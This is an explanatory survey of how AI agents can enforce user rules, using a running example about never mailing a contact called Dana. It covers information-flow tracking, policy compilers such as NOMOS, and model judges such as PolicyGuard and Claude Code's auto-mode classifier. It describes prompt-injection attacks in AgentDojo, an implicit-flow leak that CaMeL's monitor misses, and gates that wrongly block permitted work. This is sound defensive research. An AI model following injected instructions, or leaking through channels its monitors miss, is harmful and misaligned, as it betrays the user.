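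1. At 9:00 the assistant reads the salary file to answer a question about the budget. Everything it writes afterwards in that conversation now depends on the file.
2. At 9:30 it adds "Finish budget" to the user's weekly plan. The plan now carries the label too.
3. At 10:00 the user asks it to decline Dana's lunch invitation. The harness refuses to send "Sorry, I can't make it on Thursday."
4. At 14:00 a fresh conversation consults the weekly plan for a free slot and offers Dana a call on Friday. The harness refuses that as well.

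Neither message is about salaries. If the label stays on the plan, every later conversation that uses it will have the same problem.

Palumbo and colleagues measured how an information-flow policy affects task completion on AgentDojo, the set of mail and payment tasks that Kim and colleagues also used. The policy, taken from another system called FIDES, refuses any consequential call once untrusted content has entered the context. With no attack under way, an agent under this policy completed 33.2% of the tasks, while an agent whose only defence was a repeated reminder of the user's request completed 83.7%.

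Their own, more selective policy raised the rate to 62.5%. Among other things, it allows a tainted message if every destination appears in the user's request or in a trusted list. That exemption makes sense against an attacker who wants to redirect the mail, but it suits the rule about the salary file less well. A user who asks for a reply to Dana supplies her address, so the exemption would cover a reply that mentioned pay.

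Another way to limit the spread is to keep the salary file out of the main conversation. *AI Agents, Conversations, and Information Flow* (Garby, Gordon and Sands, 2026) presents LLMbda, a small programming language for agents in which a program can copy a conversation, ask the model something in the copy and then discard the copy. If the assistant reads the salary file in such a copy, the answer carries the label, but the original conversation doesn't unless the program adds the answer to it. Without the label on the original conversation, the assistant could still decline lunch.

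### Other ways to control where data goes

FIDES and CaMeL, two earlier information-flow systems for agents, use separate conversations or models to keep untrusted text away from the part of the agent that decides what to do, as Prompt Flow Integrity does. In CaMeL, one model writes a program from the user's request without reading any untrusted data, and another reads the untrusted data but can't call tools. An interpreter runs the program and tracks labels for each value. A reply to Dana would get the salary label only if the program used data from the file to write the reply. CaMeL should therefore refuse fewer harmless messages than a system that labels the whole conversation.

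According to Garby and colleagues, however, turning the checks on halves the number of AgentDojo banking tasks that CaMeL completes. Their own agent, written in LLMbda with its checks always on, did about as well on those tasks as CaMeL without checks, and resisted all but two of 1,296 attacked runs. This suggests that much of the loss comes from CaMeL's design rather than from tracking itself, though the comparison covers only one group of tasks.

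FIDES labels each value for secrecy and for trustworthiness. Its designers proved a guarantee for its particular agent loop, whereas CaMeL has no comparable proof. FIDES deliberately doesn't track secrets that affect only which branch a program takes, and it has an option, unused in its own evaluation, to let yes-or-no answers and other values with only a few possibilities past a policy. Garby and colleagues object that an auditor looking at a run can't tell whether a value that got through this way was a harmless exception or a leak.

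Data Flow Control, from the Columbia University research lab DAPLab, tracks data inside databases and lets an administrator restrict what a query may derive from particular records. For example, one rule stops a tax agent from deducting more than half the cost of a meal. It specifies the receipts table as the source and the expenses table as the destination, and it limits any expense derived from a meal receipt to 50% business use.

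The software rewrites the agent's query so that the database checks the constraint as it runs and removes any expense that breaks it. In DAPLab's test, this increased a query's running time from 100 milliseconds to 100.11. The same approach can require a published figure to combine the records of several people, so a company could release average pay but not one person's salary. This is more useful than refusing everything that depends on the salary file. But the tracking covers only movement between database tables in a single step. DAPLab has yet to extend it to data that passes between tool calls or over several turns, which is how a salary would normally reach a message to Dana.

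AgentCap can avoid tracking the data by banning combinations of permissions. An administrator could forbid any session from having permission both to read salaries and to send external mail. After the assistant reads the file, AgentCap would refuse it permission to email anyone outside the company. The check takes less than a microsecond and doesn't have to work out what influenced what. But the rule is less precise than a taint rule about Dana, since it would also stop mail to Lee. It also wouldn't by itself stop the assistant from saving a salary in a note and mailing the note in another session. Kabbinamakki Suresh and Gao list tracking across sessions and stored memory as future work.

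Bans on combinations can also conflict with other rules. AgentCap's analysis tool found that one customer-service policy made it impossible to delete a customer, because it banned combining deletion with a permission that deletion required. On AgentDojo, the full AgentCap system reduced the success rate of attacks on GPT-5.4 from 33.2% to zero, while the share of ordinary tasks completed fell by 7.2 percentage points. These results also reflect AgentCap's other checks, including one on where payment recipients come from, so they don't show how much the bans contributed.

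### Never let her find out about the merger

Taken literally, this rule covers things no mail assistant can control, because Dana might read about the merger in a newspaper. A checker could at most enforce that she doesn't learn of it through the assistant, and even for that it would have to consider messages together rather than one at a time.

Suppose Dana writes, "Are you in merger talks?" and the assistant replies, "I can't comment on that." She learns nothing from the reply if the assistant answers every such question this way, but if it would have said "No" had there been no talks, she can infer that there are talks. The exchange is the same in both cases, which differ only in what the assistant would have written in other circumstances.

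The rule therefore concerns a set of runs. Take any two runs, r and r′, that start out the same except that there is a merger in r and none in r′. If O(r) is everything Dana observes in r, the rule requires

O(r) = O(r′)

for every such pair. Because language models are partly random, a realistic version would require each observation to be equally likely in both cases. Michael Clarkson and Fred Schneider named requirements on whole sets of runs hyperproperties, in *Hyperproperties* (2010). A monitor that watches one run can't check this one directly, because it never gets to see the other half of the pair.

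Practical systems replace the rule with one they can check on a single run, such as a ban on every message to Dana that depends on the merger files. This is stricter than necessary, because a message can depend on the files without revealing anything. An approval step can make the ban less burdensome. In one of Palumbo and colleagues' examples, FORGE withholds project information from a client until it has a record of a vice-president's approval.

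Even a strict-looking rule can leave a gap, because an agent can reveal something through its choice of whether to act. Garby and colleagues show this with a bank balance, and their example adapts easily to the merger:

```
quiet = True
send = True
if merger: quiet = False
if quiet: send = False
if send: send_email("dana@rival.example", "Are you free on Friday?")
```

Dana gets this message only if there is a merger. If she knows how the program works, she can infer the merger from an innocent question about Friday. A monitor that labels variables only when the program changes them will miss this leak. When there is a merger, the program changes `quiet`, which gets the label, but skips the fourth line and so never changes `send`. Because `send` stays unlabelled, the monitor allows the message. Garby and colleagues report that CaMeL has this weakness.

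One remedy is to stop any program that tries to change an unlabelled variable inside a branch that depends on a secret. The monitor would then stop this program at the third line if there was a merger, and Dana would get no message whether or not there was one. The monitor would also stop many programs that reveal nothing secret.

Refusals can leak information too. CaMeL tries again after its monitor blocks an attempt, and whether the monitor blocks it may depend on the secret. One refusal reveals very little, but a program that can make repeated attempts can leak the secret bit by bit. Ten yes-or-no signals can identify one of 2¹⁰ = 1,024 possible merger prices.

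Garby and colleagues proved that LLMbda programs don't leak information through the branches they take, and checked the proof with the proof assistant Lean. Their theorem covers every program in the language, including agents that write and run their own code. Like most guarantees of this kind, it doesn't cover what an observer learns from whether a program finishes. It also relies on correct labels, so it doesn't protect Dana's rivals if nobody labels the merger files as secret.

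### Never write anything she would find insulting

This rule is hard to check partly because it depends on Dana's reaction, which comes after the message is sent and which she may not mention. Better information about Dana wouldn't fully solve the problem, because "insulting" has no precise boundary.

"You are a fraud" is an insult, and "The meeting is at three" normally isn't. "As I explained in my last email" and a one-word refusal of a lunch invitation are harder to classify. Two fluent speakers who know Dana and have read the whole correspondence could disagree about these without either being mistaken, and Dana herself might not be sure.

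The philosopher Friedrich Waismann called this feature of language open texture in 1945, and H. L. A. Hart applied the idea to legal rules in *The Concept of Law* (1961). Hart's example is a rule that bans vehicles from a park. An ordinary car is clearly a vehicle, but the rule doesn't settle whether bicycles or roller skates count. Adding definitions helps with the cases their author thought of, but may leave others unsettled, such as electric scooters.

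This is a different obstacle from Rice's theorem. Whether a given script would ever mail Dana has a correct answer, even if no algorithm can find it for every script. For a borderline remark, there may be no correct answer until somebody with authority decides, as a judge does with the park. Nobody has specified the prohibition precisely enough for code to decide such cases.

The user can choose a different rule that code can decide. A list of forbidden words would catch some crude insults, but it would miss sarcasm and block a message recommending an "idiot-proof" guide. FORGE and Data Flow Control both let a rule consult a language model, which can handle sarcasm but lacks the certainty of a deterministic check. The user could also require a colleague to approve every message to Dana. The harness can enforce that by checking that the approved text matches the text in the call, and the colleague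 then decides the borderline cases, whether or not Dana would agree.

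## Can a prose rule be translated into a checkable one?

Most users will write prohibitions in prose, such as "Do not send anything to dana@rival.example", rather than in a formal language like Datalog or Cedar, and companies will give their agents the policy manuals they already have. Policy translation turns this prose into formal rules that code can evaluate. A language model can do much of the translation, and only needs to do it once per policy, before the agent starts. People can then inspect the rules, and the harness can apply them without calling a model again. But if a rule is mistranslated, the harness will apply it just as reliably.

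### How NOMOS builds a rule

Yu, Kim and Choi (2026), in *NOMOS*, describe a compiler that turns a policy document into rules for checking tool calls. It works in four passes:

1. PARSE splits the document into clauses and records which section each clause came from.
2. EXTRACT asks a language model to propose rules for each clause. It does this five times, and a rule needs a majority of the five to survive.
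3. RESOLVE checks the proposed rules with ordinary code, and repairs or rejects the faulty ones.
4. MATERIALIZE writes the surviving rules to a file, with a report of every repair and rejection.

Each rule is a tuple with five parts:

r = (id, type, tools, predicate, clause)

For the mail assistant, a rule might look like this:

```
id:        MAIL-01
type:      FORBIDDEN
tools:     send_email
predicate: recipient_is_dana
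clause:    "Do not send anything to dana@rival.example."
```

The predicate is a condition that code can evaluate, and the clause is the original sentence, so an auditor can compare the two. The model chooses predicates from a list that a person wrote beforehand, with 34 entries for the three customer-service domains that Yu and colleagues worked on. It can't express a condition that isn't on the list, so the translation is only partly automatic.

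A FORBIDDEN rule blocks a call while its predicate is true, and a PRECONDITION rule blocks a call until its predicate is true. The difference matters when a fact is missing. If the harness can't identify a message's recipient, `recipient_is_dana` isn't true, so the FORBIDDEN rule lets the message through, much as a Cedar denial can fail open. A PRECONDITION rule with the predicate `recipient_is_cleared` would block it. Yu and colleagues therefore prefer preconditions for clauses about confirmation and authorisation.

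The NOMOS gate, which checks calls while the agent works, uses only facts from tool results and the user's own messages. If the agent writes "The user has approved this transfer", the gate ignores it, because the agent may be repeating a line that an attacker planted in a document.

Each confirmation from the user also covers only one attempt. In one airline run, the user confirmed a booking, the booking failed because of a formatting error, and the gate blocked the agent when it silently tried again. The agent then passed the customer to a human. Yu and colleagues defend this restriction because an agent that retries on its own can drift from what the user approved, although in this case the customer had agreed to exactly that booking.

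Tool results can also cause the gate to decide wrongly. One of the paper's banking rules permits payments to anyone in the account's transaction history, so an attacker who first sent the user a small payment might become a permitted recipient. The attacks in the tests couldn't do this, so the results don't show how serious the problem is.

### Rules that cannot work

The retail policy requires the agent to authenticate each customer at the start of the conversation by looking up their user ID from an email address or from a name and postcode. The model turned this into a rule that blocked every tool until the customer was authenticated. This included the two tools that look up user IDs, so the agent could not have authenticated any customer.

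RESOLVE repairs this defect with a single set operation. If T is the set of tools that a rule blocks, and E is the set of tools that can satisfy the rule's condition, the repaired rule blocks only

T \ E.

The model made other mistakes of this kind. It applied a confirmation rule to tools that only read data, so customers would have had to approve a flight status check. It wrote rules about arguments that the tool doesn't accept. It also required authentication in the airline domain, where no tool can authenticate anyone. RESOLVE finds these defects by comparing each rule with the published tool descriptions and two small tables about the predicates.

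Structural defects appeared in 29 of 79 proposed airline rules (36.7%) and 7 of 53 proposed retail rules (13.2%). After repairs, rejections and the merging of duplicates, 10 airline rules and 5 retail rules remained.

Yu and colleagues extracted a new set of proposed rules with RESOLVE's checks turned off. Eight of the 14 airline rules and three of the five retail rules couldn't function. A larger commercial model made some of the same mistakes, including an authentication rule that would have blocked all 14 airline tools. RESOLVE looks for deadlocks one rule at a time, so it can miss cases where two rules pass individually but each blocks the tools that would satisfy the other.

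Some defects do the opposite and produce a rule that never blocks anything. In AgentDojo's simulated office tasks, the mail tool has a field called `recipients`, but the model applied a predicate to it that reads `recipient`. The rule looked right, but it never matched a call. In AgentDojo's Slack tasks, rules with this defect let 15 of 105 attacks succeed. After the compiler replaced the predicate with a broader one, none succeeded. A rule about Dana could fail in the same way because of one letter, and the user wouldn't know until Dana received something.

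### Rules that work but are wrong

A rule can pass every structural check and still have the wrong meaning. A telecom policy told the agent to always check that a bill is overdue before sending a payment request. The model translated this into a rule that forbade payment requests while a bill was overdue, which is the only time the agent should send one.

Yu and colleagues caught this by replaying the rules over records of an agent working without the gate. In runs where the agent completed its task, the rule would have refused 47 of 49 payment requests. Their software flags a rule for a given tool if it would have refused at least 90% of the calls to that tool in those runs. The replay needs no further model calls, but it detects only rules that block too much, so it can't flag one that wrongly lets mail through to Dana.

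The airline rules contained a subtler error. The policy says customers can't modify basic economy flights, but it lets them change cabin if they keep the same flights. The same tool handles both changes. NOMOS blocked that tool for every basic economy booking, so it refused upgrades the policy permits.

The hand-written rules that Yu and colleagues used to measure violations contained the same error. Those rules also prohibited all 228 airline calls that NOMOS refused. The researchers found the mistake only when they had another language model review a sample of refusals against the full policy. Two translators can misread a clause in the same way, so a second translation that agrees with the first is weak evidence that the first is right.

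### Results on customer-service tasks

Yu and colleagues tested the gate on τ²-bench, the simulated airline and shop that Palumbo and colleagues also used. The agent ran on Gemma 4 26B, a small open-weight model. The table covers calls that changed something, such as a booking or an order. Its last column uses a looser reading of one clause in the policy.

| Tasks | Gate | Changes made | Violations | Violation rate | Rate under the looser reading |
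|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Airline | Off | 353 | 234 | 66.3% | 36.8% |
| Airline | On | 116 | 3 | 2.6% | 2.6% |
| Retail | Off | 611 | 188 | 30.8% | 13.6% |
| Retail | On | 582 | 40 | 6.9% | 5.3% |

With the gate on, the airline agent made only a third as many changes but completed more tasks, 47.6% compared with 39.2% without it. That difference could be chance, though the gain was statistically significant when Yu and colleagues required the agent to succeed on two, three or four attempts at the same task. On the retail tasks, the success rate was 50.2% with the gate and 52.4% without it, not a significant difference.

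The clause with two readings requires the agent to "list the action details and obtain explicit user confirmation (yes) to proceed" before it updates the database. Yu and colleagues read this as requiring a separate "yes" for each change. The looser reading lets one "yes" cover several changes that the agent announced together. Switching to the looser reading alone cuts the airline rate without the gate from 66.3% to 36.8%.

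Palumbo and colleagues translated the same airline clause even more loosely. Their rule accepts a confirmation anywhere in the user's earlier messages, whichever reservation it was about. A customer who confirms one cancellation has therefore met the confirmation requirement for a second, which NOMOS would refuse until the customer said "yes" again. Both systems always enforce their own rule, and a reader of the policy could defend either rule, though the policy's wording seems closer to NOMOS's stricter one.

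The violation rates cover only the 16 airline clauses and 11 retail clauses in the hand-written rules. NOMOS proposed rules for six of the eight sections in the airline policy and eight of the twelve in the retail policy. Of the 40 retail violations that remained with the gate on, 21 broke two clauses that the compiler never turned into rules. When the compiler misses a clause, the harness doesn't enforce it, and there is no visible sign of the failure.

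The violation rate on the airline tasks fell similarly for a second model, Llama 3.3 70B, from 86.9% to 7.1%. That model made only 28 changes in 250 runs with the gate on, so the 7.1% figure is imprecise. Both models are well behind the best ones now available, which may benefit less from a gate. Yu and colleagues, who work at the company Corners, published the rules and the hand-written checker but not the compiler or the gate, so outsiders can't repeat the whole experiment.

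### A fixed policy or a new one for each request

NOMOS compiles a standing policy once. Progent (Shi, He and colleagues, 2025) can instead have a language model write a new policy for each request. If the user asks the assistant to send minutes to three colleagues, Progent might permit `send_email` only for those three addresses. Ordinary code then checks each tool call, as in NOMOS, but Progent also uses the model again during the task to update the policy.

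Yu and colleagues ran both systems on AgentDojo's banking tasks, with Gemma 4 26B as the agent and as the author of the rules.

| System | Attacks that succeeded | Tasks completed under attack | Tasks completed with no attack |
|---|---|---|---|
| No defence | 46.5% | 64.9% | 79.2% |
| Progent | 5.6% | 52.1% | 62.5% |
| NOMOS | 0.0% | 67.4% | 70.8% |

Most attacks that got past Progent involved requests such as "pay the bill, like last month". The user doesn't name an account there, so a policy based on the request can't restrict the recipient and allows payment to the attacker's account. The NOMOS rule permits payments only to recipients whom the user named or who already appear in the transaction history, however the user words the request. It also blocked a legitimate payment, because the correct account number appeared only in the bill the agent had to read.

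The comparison favours NOMOS in some ways. AgentDojo has no written policy, so Yu and colleagues wrote one, knowing what the attacks were. They also revised it after seeing it interfere with ordinary tasks. They could run only the version of Progent that generates its own policies, and they had a small model write them. Progent's developers report a 1.0% attack success rate for generated policies in their own tests and 0% for hand-written ones. The difference between the two systems without an attack could also be due to chance, since there were only 16 banking tasks.

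Despite the zero for NOMOS, the agent sent money on an injected instruction in 8 of 288 attacked runs, each time to somebody already in the transaction history. The rule allowed these payments, and the benchmark didn't count them because the attacker got nothing.

### Legitimate work that the rules block

The cost of the gate varied widely between AgentDojo's four groups of tasks.

| Tasks | Completed without the gate | Completed with the gate | Attacks that succeeded, without and with the gate |
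|---|---|---|---|
| Travel | 75.0% | 70.0% | 10.0%, 3.6% |
| Banking | 79.2% | 70.8% | 46.5%, 0.0% |
| Workspace | 87.5% | 65.0% | 7.3%, 0.0% |
| Slack | 90.5% | 14.3% | 70.5%, 0.0% |

The rules mostly forbid the agent from acting on a person, address or file that the user didn't name. This suits banking, where users usually pay someone they name or have paid before. In the Slack tasks, the agent often has to find its target in something it reads, such as a link to an article that a colleague posted. An attacker's link reaches the agent the same way, so a rule based only on who named the target applies equally to both links.

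This kind of rule would also hamper the mail assistant. "Send the minutes of Tuesday's meeting to everyone who was there" names nobody, and the assistant gets all the addresses from the calendar. The rule would block the message to Dana, but also the messages to everyone else. The heavy losses in the table come from translating a broad policy against unknown attackers, so they are weak evidence about a denial that names one person.

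### Other ways to check a translation

NOMOS mainly checks whether a rule can function. Several other systems compare the rule with something else meant to express the same requirement.

*Towards Enforcing Company Policy Adherence in Agentic Workflows* (Zwerdling, Boaz and colleagues, 2025) describes a system that tests its translated rules. According to Yu and colleagues, the system has a language model write guard code for each tool, along with examples of calls that comply with the policy and calls that break it. It then rewrites the code until it handles the examples correctly. The tests can catch a rule that was translated backwards, as the telecom rule was. But the model writes the code and the examples from the same policy text. If it assumes that "send" means only email, it may write neither code nor a test for calendar invitations, and every test will pass.

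VeriGuard (Miculicich, Parmar and colleagues, 2025) uses proof. A contract states what must hold before a piece of code runs and what must hold afterwards, and a program called a static verifier tries to prove that the code meets the contract for every possible input. A contract for code that checks calls against the rule about Dana could be

check(call) = allow ⇒ dana@rival.example ∉ recipients(call).

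A proof is much stronger than a set of tests because it covers calls that no tester thought of. But someone still has to decide whether `recipients` includes the people invited to a calendar event. If it doesn't, the verifier will prove the code correct even though it lets Dana get the invitation. Yu and colleagues also point out that VeriGuard relies on a language model during the task to extract the values that the code checks, and the proof doesn't cover that step.

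Amazon sells policy translation as part of AgentCore, its service for running agents. A developer describes a rule in English, and AgentCore Policy drafts it in Cedar. The service checks the draft against the descriptions of the available tools and uses automated reasoning to look for problems such as a policy that allows everything or a condition that can never be true. These checks would probably catch a rule about a field that doesn't exist. They can't determine whether the developer wanted to block invitations, since a policy that blocks them and one that allows them can both be valid.

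Palumbo and colleagues check the translation in both directions. Their coverage check tests whether at least one formal rule represents each requirement in the prose, and their faithfulness check tests whether the prose justifies each formal rule. The coverage check is meant to catch omissions like the two retail clauses that NOMOS missed. The researchers acknowledge that the translation itself has no formal guarantee. A rule that blocks only email to Dana would arguably pass both checks, because it represents the user's sentence and the sentence justifies it.

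### Translating the rule back into prose

Another option is to turn each formal rule back into English and compare it with the original sentence. *Extracting Next Generation Access Control Policies from Natural Language Using LLMs* (Habib, Zhang and Haider, 2026) tested this on 714 policy sentences from documents for health-record, course-registration and conference systems. Next Generation Access Control is a US standard that represents a policy as a graph of users, resources and the permissions between them.

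In their system, a language model fills in a fixed form for each sentence, stating who may, must or must not do what, to which resource and under which condition. Ordinary code turns the forms into the graph and writes each rule as a plain English sentence. A separate model call then judges whether the original sentence states that rule. Suppose a sentence lets a user see a patient's medical identifier, but the rule grants access to the whole record. The graph is well formed, so structural checks can easily miss the error, but a reader comparing the two sentences can spot it.

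Habib and colleagues planted 120 errors of this kind. Back-translation found 90.8% of them, compared with 9.2% for an earlier system's structural checks. In the real output, their markers judged 31 sentences to have serious errors. The back-translation check, together with a few simple rules, sent 75 sentences to a person for review, including 26 of the 31. If the reviewers corrected everything they were sent, five of the 714 sentences (0.7%) would still have serious errors. A company with a long policy manual would have far fewer rules to review by hand.

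The five errors the check missed all stayed close to the original wording, and three of them dropped a condition from the rule. Missing a dropped condition is worrying because a permission such as "Students can register until Friday" becomes permanent without its deadline. If "Do not send anything to Dana until the contract is signed" loses its condition, the assistant will still refuse to write to her after the signing, which is annoying but easier to notice.

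The software that enforces a policy can also lose a condition that the translation preserved. Habib and colleagues loaded their graphs into the Policy Machine, the standard's reference software, and it returned the expected result for all 390 test requests. But the Policy Machine can't evaluate conditions, so an ordinary export would have granted 98 of the 715 permissions more widely than the text did. They recommend leaving conditional permissions out and having the application check them instead.

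Habib and colleagues report that 95.7% of the translations were faithful, but they checked only whether each rule matched its sentence, not whether it matched what the author wanted. They also counted a translation as faithful if it had only a minor problem, such as a name that was slightly too broad or too narrow, and 77.0% had no problem. In a denylist, a name that is slightly too narrow can let a message out. Only 50 of the 1,148 rules were prohibitions, so the result is better evidence about permissions than about sentences like the one about Dana.

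### Clauses that do not become rules

Bouchekir, Safin and Momcilovic (2026), in *From Natural Language Policies to Executable Obligations*, built a system that compiles an in-car assistant's policy into checkable rules. One clause says that when the assistant turns on the air conditioning, it must close any window that is open more than 20%. The compiler turns this into a rule that names the tool for reading window positions, the threshold and the tool for closing a window. If the assistant proposes to turn on the air conditioning but leaves out the window steps, the harness sends the draft back with the missing calls. Some clauses can't be translated, and the system handles those explicitly.

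If the compiler can't match a rule's arguments to a real tool, it makes the rule advisory. A language model then decides whether a possible breach is worth raising with the agent. This is better than dropping the rule, but it no longer guarantees anything. If a user wrote "Do not send anything to Dana" and the system made that rule advisory, it should tell the user.

On 30 test tasks, the agent with this system succeeded on all three attempts at 53.3% of them, one task more than the organisers' baseline (50.0%). Across single attempts, it did best (90%) on tasks that tested whether it would admit that something was unavailable, where code could look up most of the relevant facts. It did worst (50%) on ambiguous requests. Bouchekir and colleagues explain that code can check that the agent asked a question and got a "yes", but not whether it should have asked. Translating a policy into code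 has a similar problem when the policy itself is ambiguous.

### One sentence about Dana, three correct programs

Let M be the set of actions that the user meant to forbid, and D the set that the formal rule forbids. The rule is faithful if

D = M.

A denylist can miss actions the user meant to prohibit, which then go ahead, and it can block actions the user didn't mean to prohibit. A verifier can compare the denylist with another formal description, such as a contract. It can't compare the denylist with the set of actions the user meant to prohibit, because nobody has written that set down. Any attempt to write it down is another translation, which may contain its own mistakes.

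The user may not even have decided what belongs in M. Here are three translations of "Do not send anything to dana@rival.example", where `Recipient` covers everyone to whom a call would deliver something, including people invited to a calendar event:

```
// Mail rule
Deny(a) :- Tool(a, "send_email"), Recipient(a, "dana@rival.example").

// Delivery rule
Deny(a) :- Recipient(a, "dana@rival.example").

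// Material rule
Deny(a) :- Recipient(a, "dana@rival.example"), CompanyMaterial(a).
```

The mail rule is defensible because the user gave an email address, and "sending" something to an email address usually means emailing it. Under the delivery rule, "anything" has its literal meaning, which includes a calendar invitation because it arrives at that address. Under the material rule, "anything" means documents and information, which is often what people mean when they say not to send a competitor anything. This rule relies on the harness to label company material, so it has the same difficulties as information-flow tracking.

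| Proposed call | Mail rule | Delivery rule | Material rule |
|---|---|---|---|
| Email Dana the minutes | Refused | Refused | Refused |
| Email Dana to decline lunch | Refused | Refused | Sent |
| Invite Dana to a call, giving only the time | Sent | Refused | Sent |
| Invite Dana to a call, with the minutes attached | Sent | Refused | Refused |

All three rules are consistent, none blocks its own preconditions, and each uses only facts that the harness could supply. A verifier could prove that the harness enforces any of them perfectly, and that the delivery rule blocks everything that either of the other two blocks. These proofs would show which rule is strictest, but not which one the user meant.

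Back-translation might not settle it either. The mail rule comes back as "The assistant must not email dana@rival.example", and a judge could reasonably agree that the user's sentence states this. The user might also agree on a quick reading, because nothing in it would remind them of calendars.

Formal methods are better used here to find cases where the translations disagree. Software can compare the mail rule with the delivery rule and find a tool call that only one of them blocks, such as sending a calendar invitation for Friday. The assistant can then ask, "Should Dana be able to get calendar invitations from you?" Most people can answer that more easily than they can review a line of Datalog, and the answer rules out at least one translation. But software can compare only the translations that a person or model has proposed. If none of them covers shared documents, the assistant won't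 ask about shared documents.

If the user doesn't answer, the delivery rule is the safest choice for a prohibition about one person, because the user is more likely to notice a blocked invitation than one sent by mistake.

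## Can a second model check what a program cannot?

Suppose Dana writes to the user from a private address and signs the message "Dana". The denylist entry lists only her work address, so the harness would let the assistant reply. A second language model that reads the user's rule, the email thread and the proposed reply could recognise that the recipient is Dana. It could also flag a sarcastic remark that contains no forbidden word, although some borderline cases would have no correct answer because of open texture.

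A language model that checks whether another model follows the rules is called a model judge. Two of the reasons the acting model breaks rules don't apply to the judge. The harness can include the rule in every call, so the rule can't drop out during a long session, and the judge has no task of its own to finish.

Many rules also depend on what people said. *PolicyGuard* (Kang, Yu and Hwang, 2026) counts 43 requirements in the policy for τ²-bench's simulated airline, 29 of which depend on the conversation or on earlier tool results. Code can track the tool results, but it handles conversation badly. Palumbo and colleagues' published airline rules detect a customer's consent by searching for listed keywords, so they can miss consent phrased differently.

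### Judges that read the rule and the call

PolicyGuard places a judge between the agent and its tools:

1. Before the agent starts work, a model turns the written policy into a checklist for each tool that can change something.
2. When the agent proposes such a change, the harness holds the call and sends the judge the call, the policy, the checklist and the conversation. Calls that only read data skip this step.
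3. The judge marks each requirement as met or not met, and then passes or blocks the call.
4. If it blocks the call, the agent receives a message of one to three sentences about what is missing and what to do next.

The message to the mail assistant might be, "This address belongs to Dana, whom the user has ruled out. Send the minutes to the others and tell the user."

The judge needs the conversation to do this. When Kang and colleagues removed it from the judge's input, the agent failed all 104 runs of tasks that required a change, compared with a success rate of 26% when the judge had it. They also give a formula for the loss. Let A be the proposed call, H the history before it, and p the probability that the call complies, given both. If squared error measures the judge's mistakes, the lowest average error for a judge that sees only A is

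E[p(1 − p)] + E[Var(p | A)].

The first term remains even when the judge has the full history, and the second is the error added by leaving the history out. Suppose the assistant proposes the same message to Dana in two equally common situations, and in one of them the user has since written, "You can mail Dana again." The history determines the answer in both cases, so p is 0 or 1 and the first term is zero. A judge that sees only the call has to treat both cases alike, so the second term is ¼, the same error as guessing 50% each time.

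Kholkar and Ahuja (2025), in *Policy-as-Prompt*, start with the design documents for a company's software. A model extracts and sorts the rules, and a second model checks the result. The system then adds examples and writes a prompt for the judge. A security engineer reviews the prompt. The judge replies in a fixed format, which lets ordinary code allow the request, block it or raise an alert.

In tests on two applications, with 100 inputs and 100 outputs each, GPT-4o judged correctly 68% to 73% of the time. GPT-4o is an old model, and these figures don't separate missed violations from false alarms. The extraction step did worse. The best model found 53% of the rules that engineers had identified for one application and 19% for the other, and the judge can't check for rules that are missing from its prompt.

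OpenAI's gpt-oss-safeguard, an open-weight model for classifying text, takes the developer's written policy as part of its input, so the developer can change a rule without training a new classifier.

### The classifier in Claude Code's auto mode

In auto mode, Claude Code uses a judge in place of the user who would otherwise approve each action. According to Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode*, file reads and edits inside the project go ahead without it. Shell commands, web requests and most other actions go through two stages:

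1. The model answers yes or no to blocking the action, without reasoning first, and has instructions to block if in doubt. If it answers no, the action runs.
2. If it answers yes, it receives the same material again, reasons about it and gives a final answer.

The second model's prompt describes which systems count as the user's own, which kinds of action to block and which exceptions to allow. The model must check the action against the blocking rules, then the exceptions, then what the user authorised. If it blocks the action, the agent gets the reason and can try something safer. After three blocks in a row, or 20 in a session, Claude Code goes back to asking the user.

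The harness gives this classifier the user's messages and the agent's tool calls, but not the agent's messages or tool results. This keeps the agent's justifications and any instructions planted in a document away from the classifier. Anthropic found that including the omitted material made the classifier worse at catching overeager actions, whereas PolicyGuard's judge failed without the dialogue.

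The two results are compatible because the tasks differ. A judge can recognise a command that deletes a shared branch without reading the agent's commentary, but it learns little from a customer's "yes" without the question before it. If the assistant asks, "Shall I leave Dana out?" and the customer replies, "No, include her," a judge that receives only the reply has to guess who "her" is.

Claude Code still applies its deny rules before the classifier, so a working entry about Dana doesn't depend on the classifier's judgement. Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026) also describes "hard deny" rules, which tell the classifier never to approve certain actions, even at a user's request. Organisations can add their own. Hard deny rules resemble deny-overrides, except that a model has to recognise that the rule applies.

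### A model that writes a check for each request

GuardAgent, which Zhen Xiang and colleagues presented in 2025, uses a model to write code instead of a verdict. The guard model receives the safety rules together with the agent's input and proposed output. It chooses functions from a fixed toolbox, writes a short program with them and runs it, and the program's result decides whether the action is acceptable. For the rule about Dana, the program might be:

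```
banned = contacts.addresses_of("Dana")
recipients = call.to + call.cc + call.bcc
allow = not any(r in banned for r in recipients)
```

This would catch every address on Dana's contact card, but not a private address that appears only in an email thread. Kang and colleagues note that GuardAgent's toolbox has no function for reading the conversation.

The design translates the policy into a new program for each request. It can adapt to cases that the policy's writers didn't foresee, and it leaves code that an auditor can read afterwards. But nobody can inspect the program before it takes effect, which is possible with compiled rules. The model could include `call.bcc` in one program and omit it from the next.

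### A model that only fills in labels

*MetaPermit* (Ma, Hariri and colleagues, 2026) limits the model to answering five questions for each proposed call by choosing from fixed lists. Ordinary code then applies fixed rules to the answers.

| Question | Possible answers |
|---|---|
| Does the user want an action? | true, false |
| How clear is the user's goal? | clear, ambiguous, incomprehensible |
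| How risky is the action? | high, low |
| Does the tool serve the goal? | direct, prerequisite, supporting, misaligned |
| Do the call's arguments fit the request? | aligned, misaligned |

In the paper's example, Alice asks her agent to refund Bob an overpayment of $1,500. While looking up the transaction, the agent reads a note from an attacker, Eve, who poses as Alice and asks it to send Eve $1,500. The agent proposes that payment. The model labels it "true, clear, high, direct, misaligned", because a transfer serves Alice's goal but she never named Eve as the recipient. The payment to Bob gets the same labels except the last, which is "aligned".

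The code goes down the list of rules and stops at the first match.

| Rule | Condition | Verdict | Payment to Eve | Payment to Bob |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | The user wants no action | Deny | No match | No match |
| 2 | The goal is incomprehensible | Deny | No match | No match |
| 3 | The tool doesn't serve the goal | Deny | No match | No match |
| 4 | The arguments don't fit the request | Deny | **Denied** | No match |
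| 5 | The goal is ambiguous and the risk high | Deny | | No match |
| 6 | The risk is high and the tool only supporting | Deny | | No match |
| 7 | The risk is low | Allow | | No match |
| 8 | The goal is clear and the tool direct or a prerequisite | Allow | | **Allowed** |
| 9 | Anything else | Deny | | |

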